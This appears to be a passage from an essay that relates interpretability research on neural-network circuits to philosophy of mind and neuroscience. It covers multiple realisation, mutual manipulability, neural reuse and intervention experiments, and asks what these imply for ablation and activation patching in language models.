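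*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both are versions of one algorithm. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and combining the groups leaves one. Similarly, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) compares hundreds of circuits and concludes that the two architectures also represent the numbers in equivalent ways, so they would not differ at this more detailed level either.

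New inputs can sometimes settle such a dispute. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) describes two ways of sorting, only one of which keeps working on longer lists, so testing a model on longer lists can reveal which one it uses. Clock addition with a fixed modulus has only finitely many pairs of numbers, so no new input can separate two networks that get every pair right. Whether the clock and pizza circuits are the same therefore depends on the level at which someone compares them.

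## How neuroscience and philosophy of mind individuate parts of the brain

Long before anyone compared trained networks, philosophers asked whether different mechanisms can do the same thing. They have debated since the 1960s whether two creatures can be in the same mental state while different things happen in their brains. The answer depends on what counts as the same mental state and what counts as the same brain state. Neuroscientists have had to address the question about brain states in practice, because mapping a brain requires deciding where one part ends and the next begins.

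### One mental state in many brains

In the late 1950s, some philosophers proposed that every type of mental state is identical to a type of brain state. Their favourite example was pain, which they identified with the firing of C-fibres, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Neuroscience* notes that these fibres turned out to be related to only one aspect of pain transmission. Hilary Putnam raised a more basic objection in 1967. Mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain, so if pain is one physical and chemical state, they must all share it, and so must any robot or alien that could feel pain. Putnam thought this was almost certainly false. The alternative is multiple realisation, the thesis that many different physical states can realise the same mental state.

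Jerry Fodor used the same idea in 1974 to argue that psychology doesn't reduce to physical science. A reduction would need a law linking each psychological kind to a physical kind. If pain is state A in humans, B in octopuses and C in robots, the law has to link pain to "A or B or C", with more states added for other kinds of creature. Fodor doubted that such a list would count as a kind in any physical science. Mousetraps are similar, since a spring trap and a sheet of glue have little in common except that they catch mice.

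According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, some philosophers went further and argued that one person's brain may realise the same mental state differently at different times, for example after an injury. This version is closest to the case of one network with several circuits for the same task. Critics reply that people who recover a lost ability usually perform it worse than before, so it may not be quite the same ability.

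David Lewis thought that multiple realisation and identity were compatible. The winning lottery number can be 61 one week and 03 the next, and similarly, pain could be one state in human nervous systems and another in those of molluscs. Circuit researchers also limit their claims to a particular system when they describe "the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small". But if every claim covers only one individual at one time, it is hard to see how such claims could lead to a general science.

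All these arguments assume that someone can tell neural kinds A, B and C apart without mentioning pain. Putnam wrote about physical and chemical states of the brain but never explained how to count them.

### Counting brain states as neuroscientists do

In *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1997, expanded in 1999), Bechtel and Mundale call the notion of a brain state a philosopher's fiction. Neuroscientists talk about activity in a brain area, so what counts as the same brain state depends on how they mark out areas. Bechtel and Mundale argue that neuroscientists do this partly by psychological function and by comparing species.

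One of Paul Broca's patients could say only the syllable "tan" after an injury to part of the left frontal lobe, and Broca inferred that this part produces articulate speech. His inference depends on the assumption that the same area does the same job in other people. Researchers make a similar assumption across species when they study vision in macaques to learn about humans. These methods often work, though they should fail if different brains realised the same abilities in very different ways. Bechtel and Mundale also point out that brain-imaging studies average over many people and still find clear patterns. This is good evidence that people's brains have something in common, but it can't show how much they differ, because averaging cancels out individual differences.

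Bechtel and Mundale think multiple realisation seems obvious because philosophers compare mental states coarsely and brain states finely. If hunger is whatever makes an animal look for food, then humans and octopuses both have it, but their brain states may also match when compared as coarsely. If hunger includes which foods an animal looks for and how it finds them, then humans and octopuses differ in both their hunger and their brain states. Bechtel and Mundale expect one kind of brain state for each kind of mental state when both are compared at the same level of detail.

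It is sensible to compare psychological and neural descriptions at the same grain, or level of detail, but no common scale exists for measuring the grain of both. Someone who keeps adjusting the two descriptions until they match will therefore always find a match. Researchers who compare neural networks face the same difficulty when they decide whether "sort the list, then check it" is one algorithm or several.

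*Testing Multiple Realizability*, a reply to Bechtel and Mundale, objects to their choice of evidence. It argues that the dispute should be tested on traits that evolved separately, not on homologous traits, which species share because they inherited them from a common ancestor. Humans and macaques both inherited a primate visual system, so their visual areas correspond, as expected. This doesn't show whether evolution would arrive at the same areas if it started again.

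McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, object that artificial networks are a harder case than other animals. To say that a network shares a brain area with us, one would have to define the area by its function alone. The prefrontal cortex, for instance, would be whatever carries out executive function (the control of one's own thoughts and actions). But then silicon could realise the prefrontal cortex as well as cells can, so multiple realisation would reappear at the level of brain areas. This is a strong objection, because the definition that lets mental states be identical to brain states also allows different physical materials to realise the same mental state, as Putnam argued.

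They also argue that neuroscience could be useful to psychology even if multiple realisation is true. A pawn can be a piece of plastic, a coconut or an icon on a screen, because what makes it a pawn is how it may move. But someone working out the rules by watching a game would learn a lot from seeing that eight pieces have the same shape. Similarly, an attention head can be a useful clue to a mechanism even if another network would implement that mechanism differently.

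Lawrence Shapiro asks when physical differences between two devices make them different realisations of the same kind. An aluminium corkscrew and a steel one are not different realisations, because the metal makes no difference to how they pull corks. Shapiro argues that devices that work in importantly different ways have so little in common that grouping them together is of little scientific interest. Renumbering the heads in a layer is like changing the corkscrew's metal. The clock and pizza networks are harder to classify because they work differently only at some levels of description.

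### Areas, wires and cell types

Some methods for dividing the brain start with structure. At the beginning of the twentieth century, Korbinian Brodmann mapped 47 areas of the human cortex by the cell types and thickness of its layers. He also compared 55 species and gave the same number to areas that seemed to correspond. His aim, though, was a theory of function, and Bechtel and Mundale think this is why differences between cells seemed worth mapping.

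Later maps are finer. Bechtel and Mundale describe work by Daniel Felleman and David van Essen, who in 1991 divided the macaque's visual cortex, mostly three of Brodmann's areas, into 32. Their three main criteria were not equally useful:

| Criterion | What researchers compare | Visual areas it helped identify |
|---|---|---|
| Cell architecture | Cell types and layers | A minority |
| Topography | How an area maps the visual field | About half |
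| Connectivity | Which other areas an area connects to | Nearly all |

Bechtel and Mundale rightly emphasise that topography and connectivity both matter for function, but researchers can trace a connection without knowing what its signals are for. So this example shows less than the brain-injury studies about whether neuroscientists need psychology to draw boundaries between brain areas.

Wiring doesn't always divide the brain neatly. Researchers had proposed two visual pathways in monkeys, one for what an object is and one for where it is. Felleman and van Essen found roughly 300 of the 992 possible connections among 32 visual areas, about a third, and many of them run between the two pathways. The pathways still describe broad tendencies, but they aren't separate parts in the way two organs are.

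Neuroscientists can also sort cells by which genes are active in them. In a 2023 atlas of the mouse brain, Zizhen Yao and colleagues grouped cells at several levels, from 34 broad classes down to 5,322 clusters. The number of cell types therefore depends on the level of detail, just as the number of features in a network depends on the size of the dictionary. One advantage of the atlas over many feature dictionaries is that its small groups fit inside its larger ones by design.

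These structural parts match functional ones only sometimes. In one case where they seem to match, researchers used genetic markers to separate two groups of cells in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that is important for memory. When they controlled each group separately, the results suggested that one helps mice tell similar places apart and the other helps them apply a memory to new places.

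*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in the prefrontal cortex where researchers could still decode information about an animal's task after excluding every neuron that individually responded to it. The information was spread over many neurons that seemed uninformative one at a time. However, decoding information from a group of neurons doesn't show that the brain uses it. Hu and colleagues note that researchers can decode an object's category from much of the human visual system, but only some of these areas predict how people categorise the object.

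### A boundary for each phenomenon

Philosophers of science have tried to say what makes something a part of a mechanism, whether or not it is also a recognised anatomical part. The best-known answer is Carl Craver's account of mutual manipulability, from 2007. A component belongs to the mechanism for some behaviour if

1. it is physically part of the system that shows the behaviour,
2. changing the component's activity changes the behaviour, and
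3. changing the behaviour changes the component's activity.

The roundworm *C. elegans*, for example, backs away when someone touches its head. A touch-sensitive neuron called ALML fires when this happens, and without it the worm fails to back away properly. The neuron is therefore part of the mechanism for backing away. Craver's conditions also explain why the increase in blood flow that brain scanners detect isn't part of the mechanism for a mental task. Blood flow rises when someone performs the task, but preventing the rise would not stop them from performing it.

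On this account, a mechanism's boundary always depends on a phenomenon. Craver, Glennan and Povich write in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* that there is "no mechanism of the worm". There is a mechanism for reversing and another for laying eggs, and the same neuron could belong to both. Biologists have a complete wiring diagram of the worm's 302 neurons, but they can't determine from the diagram alone which neurons belong to which mechanism. This account matches the middle view of circuits.

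A main objection concerns the third condition. To show that one thing affects another, an experimenter has to change the first without changing the second by some other route. But the worm's reversing partly consists of its neurons firing, so nobody can change the whole behaviour first and then see whether its parts change. *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) argues that the interventions the account requires are therefore impossible.

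Craver and colleagues responded by replacing the behaviour as a whole with its beginning and its end. The touch is the beginning and the backward movement is the end. In their revised test, an experimenter

- touches the worm and records ALML while the worm backs away,
- touches the worm with ALML inhibited and checks whether the movement changes, and
- stimulates ALML without a touch and checks whether the worm moves backward.

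If all three experiments succeed and the neuron's activity matches across them, ALML lies on a causal path from the touch to the movement. For example, a touch might make the neuron fire in rhythmic bursts, while an electrode makes it fire steadily at 80 times per second. If the steady firing moves the worm, that doesn't show that the bursts normally do.

Baumgartner and Casini argue that this turns membership of a mechanism into ordinary causation. Touching the worm changes the input, but changing the phenomenon itself, the link between touch and movement, would mean rewiring the worm. They also object that the revised test can confirm that something is a part but can never rule anything out. Craver and colleagues accept that some parts fail the test. For example, either kidney can regulate the concentration of the blood alone, so removing one has no effect, even though both normally contribute.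 A test that can't rule anything out is seriously limited as a way to draw a boundary, because a boundary has to exclude things.

### Regions with many jobs

Researchers may know that a region contributes to a task without knowing what to call its contribution. Broca's area, a standard example of a speech region, is also active when people plan movements or watch others act. In *After Phrenology* (2014), Michael Anderson argues that it is normal for a region to be involved in such different tasks. According to his theory of neural reuse, evolution and learning put existing circuits to new uses, often without ending the old ones, so new abilities come mostly from new combinations of old parts.

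Reuse makes it risky to infer what someone is thinking from which region is active. Suppose a region is active in 80% of tasks that involve fear and 40% of tasks that don't, and that half of all tasks involve fear. Seeing the region active raises the probability that the task involves fear only from 50% to 67%.

One response is to look for a single function general enough to cover all of a region's tasks. Cathy Price and Karl Friston suggested in 2005 that "sensorimotor integration" is the function of a region on the underside of the left hemisphere that is active in reading, naming pictures and several other tasks. That label fits all the tasks but is too broad to predict much about any of them. Others hold that a region's function varies with context. Mace (2025), in *Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions*, finds this view unsatisfying because it doesn't explain how researchers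 establish a region's function in a given context, except by stipulating it. Anderson instead describes a region by its profile, a record of how strongly it takes part in many kinds of task. This avoids forcing one label on the region, but the profile depends on which tasks are included.

Neuroscientists design tasks using psychologists' categories, such as attention, memory and fear, which together make up what philosophers call a cognitive ontology. If no region or network of regions corresponds to "attention", the category itself may be wrong. Some researchers therefore want to revise the categories to fit the brain.

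The two visual pathways are a modest success for this approach. Bechtel and Mundale think that researchers would probably not have separated "what" from "where" using behavioural data alone. However, researchers usually base the experiments they use to revise the old categories on those same categories. With data from a task designed to test memory, they might split memory in two, but they are much less likely to find a category that cuts across memory and perception.

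Neither side should expect brain regions to match psychological categories perfectly. If reuse is common, a psychological category could correspond to a particular pattern of cooperation between regions, even though each region also does other things. Li and Subramani found that language models use many of the same blocks for unrelated tasks, which leaves open the same possibility for models.

### What an intervention says about function

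Modern tools let neuroscientists target parts of the brain much more precisely than an injury does. In optogenetics, researchers genetically modify chosen neurons so that light can switch them on or off. Mace asks how researchers get from such an experiment to a claim about what the neurons are for.

In a well-known series of experiments, Susumu Tonegawa's lab tagged cells in the dentate gyrus that were active while mice explored a new place. The researchers later reactivated those cells while the mice learned to fear a different place. Back in the first place, the mice froze, although nothing bad had happened to them there. The researchers concluded that the cells store a memory of the first place. According to Mace, at least six functions fit this result. The cells could

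- store the whole memory,
- store part of it,
- hold an index to a memory stored in the cortex,
- keep similar memories distinct,
- complete a memory from a fragment, or
- play a supporting role that lets another structure do one of these jobs.

Some of these are compatible, but storing the whole memory and holding only an index to it are not. Either would explain the freezing, because activating an index would also bring back the memory. The researchers favoured the storage explanation because earlier work had led them to look for stored memories in this area. An experiment can therefore show convincingly that a part matters without establishing what it does.

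Mace recommends "subtractive analysis", in which researchers choose a few candidate functions and design comparisons that separate them. For example, Brian Bernier and colleagues inhibited the dentate gyrus while mice were learning to fear a place and found that the mice needed it to form the memory. Inhibiting it later didn't stop mice from remembering, which seemed to rule out a role in retrieval. But when the experiment included a similar, harmless place, the effect of inhibition depended on whether the mice already knew the harmless place. The researchers concluded that the dentate gyrus helps with one part of retrieval, telling similar places apart.

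The standard version of the experiment was too simple to reveal this. Mace therefore suggests varying experimental tasks more, even if that makes results harder to compare between laboratories. She also notes that even with better tasks, researchers can't hold the rest of the circuit fixed while they change one part, and their list of candidate functions always comes partly from earlier research and their own interests.

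### What carries over to networks

Craver and colleagues' revised test fits activation patching quite well. For indirect object identification, the beginning is the prompt about Mary and John, and the end is the model's preference for "Mary". Researchers can record a name mover head's activation during the run, ablate the head, or copy its activation into a run on another prompt. The kidney problem also arises here, because backup heads hide most of the effect of ablating the name mover heads.

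Their matching rule is useful for networks too. In Yavuz's experiment on capital cities, setting the selected neurons to zero took them far outside their normal range, so a strict version of the rule would reject that evidence. It would also reject many experiments that silence a neuron completely, so neuroscientists would probably want a looser rule for inhibition. Network researchers need a looser rule less because they can choose the exact replacement value.

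Disabling part of a brain or a neural network can mislead researchers about that part's importance, but not always in the same direction. Hu and colleagues report that briefly silencing one song area in zebra finches disrupts singing immediately, whereas destroying the area disrupts it only temporarily. The immediate effect makes the area look more important than it is, because the sudden loss also disturbs downstream circuits that can eventually function without it. In a language model, later attention heads can compensate for an ablated head within a single run, so the ablated head may look less important than it is. The model's weights don't change during the experiment, so the model has no counterpart to the bird's slow recovery.

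Neuroscience also offers a design for testing redundancy. Before a delayed movement, neurons in both halves of a mouse's motor cortex show activity that predicts the movement. When Nuo Li and colleagues briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the normal pattern. When they silenced both, the pattern did not return before the delay ended. Each half can therefore maintain this activity and restore it in the other. To run a similar test on two circuits for the same task in a neural network, researchers could ablate each one alone and then both together, while recording activity in the circuit left intact. Accuracy alone would not show whether that circuit was already doing the task or took over after the ablation.

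### Where the comparison breaks down

Researchers can hold the rest of a neural network fixed while they change one part, which Mace complains they can't do with a circuit in the brain. They can read every weight, set any activation to a chosen value and run the same input twice with identical results. They can also test many combinations of removals. Parameter decomposition, for example, includes a check that "unneeded" pieces stay unneeded whichever of them are removed together. This gives researchers a way to rule parts out, which Baumgartner and Casini find missing from the revised test, although no decomposition of a language model has yet fully passed the check.

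Mace's other limit remains even with better access, because someone with all of a network's weights still has to think of the possible functions before testing them. Large sets of circuits fit the same small network, so even complete data can be consistent with several explanations. When interpretability researchers can't decide between two accounts, they can blame missing measurements less often than neuroscientists can, so their disagreements are better evidence that the question is underspecified.

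Biologists can also identify a part's function from its history. On one common view, a heart's function is to pump blood and not to make a thumping sound, because hearts survived natural selection by pumping. Attention heads have no ancestors, though training resembles selection in some respects, and researchers can save every stage of it. But training rewards the whole network's predictions on all its data, so it doesn't single out one task as a particular head's function. Mace's approach suits networks better because it defines a part's function by its contribution to a larger system's abilities instead of its history, though the researcher must then choose which ability to consider.

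Brodmann could give areas in different species the same number because related species inherit similar brains. Separately trained networks inherit nothing from one another, so similarities between them are more like traits that evolved independently. By the standard of *Testing Multiple Readability*, comparing such networks therefore gives better evidence about multiple realisation than comparing humans with macaques. However, networks with the same architecture and training data face much more similar pressures than distant species do, and two models fine-tuned from the same base model share an ancestor.

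### Philosophers on interpretability

Several philosophers use this literature to advise interpretability researchers. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, recommend studying complex networks as biologists study organisms, by dividing a system into functions, locating them and testing them with interventions. They want to know how a network works as a whole, because explanations of single outputs don't predict what it will do in new situations. Their example is the image model CLIP, which labels an apple as a phone if someone sticks a note saying "phone" on it. Researchers could explain this once they had found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

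This goal is in tension with Craver's claim that there is no mechanism of the worm. If every mechanism is a mechanism for some phenomenon, an account of the whole network needs either a list of phenomena or one phenomenon that covers everything. For a language model, the obvious single phenomenon is next-word prediction, and parameter decomposition comes close to adopting it, since it tries to preserve the model's full output on ordinary text. But a phenomenon that broad includes every part the model ever uses, so it can't by itself determine how to divide those parts into mechanisms.

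Philosophers also disagree about whether there is one right division. Williams and colleagues draw on biology to argue that there isn't. A neuron firing can be one step in a larger mechanism or a mechanism itself, made of ion channels, and neither description is more real. They conclude that when a larger dictionary splits a feature, researchers shouldn't assume something has gone wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the realist side and define mechanistic interpretability partly by its search for explanations that refer to things really present in the network.

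The biological examples support what Williams and colleagues say about levels, but they don't settle the dispute. Ion channels are parts of neurons, so a biologist can accept descriptions at both levels without contradiction. When two sparse autoencoders of the same size divide the same activations along different directions, their features aren't related as part and whole. A pluralist can still say that both divisions are useful, but has to explain how they fit together or what each is useful for.

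A smaller disagreement concerns behavioural tests. Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner consider interventions inside a network more promising than purely behavioural tests. Williams and colleagues think this contrast is misleading, because researchers need behavioural studies to decide what to explain and to narrow down the possible mechanisms. Bernier's experiment supports Williams and colleagues, since the same intervention became much more informative once the researchers gave the mice a better task.

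Hu and colleagues would treat the right level of description as a hypothesis. If the individual heads change between networks but their joint organisation stays the same, the organisation is a better candidate for the mechanism than the heads are. Experiments can therefore address part of the philosophical dispute, but stability alone can't decide it, because the most stable description, a single step from input to output, is also the least informative.
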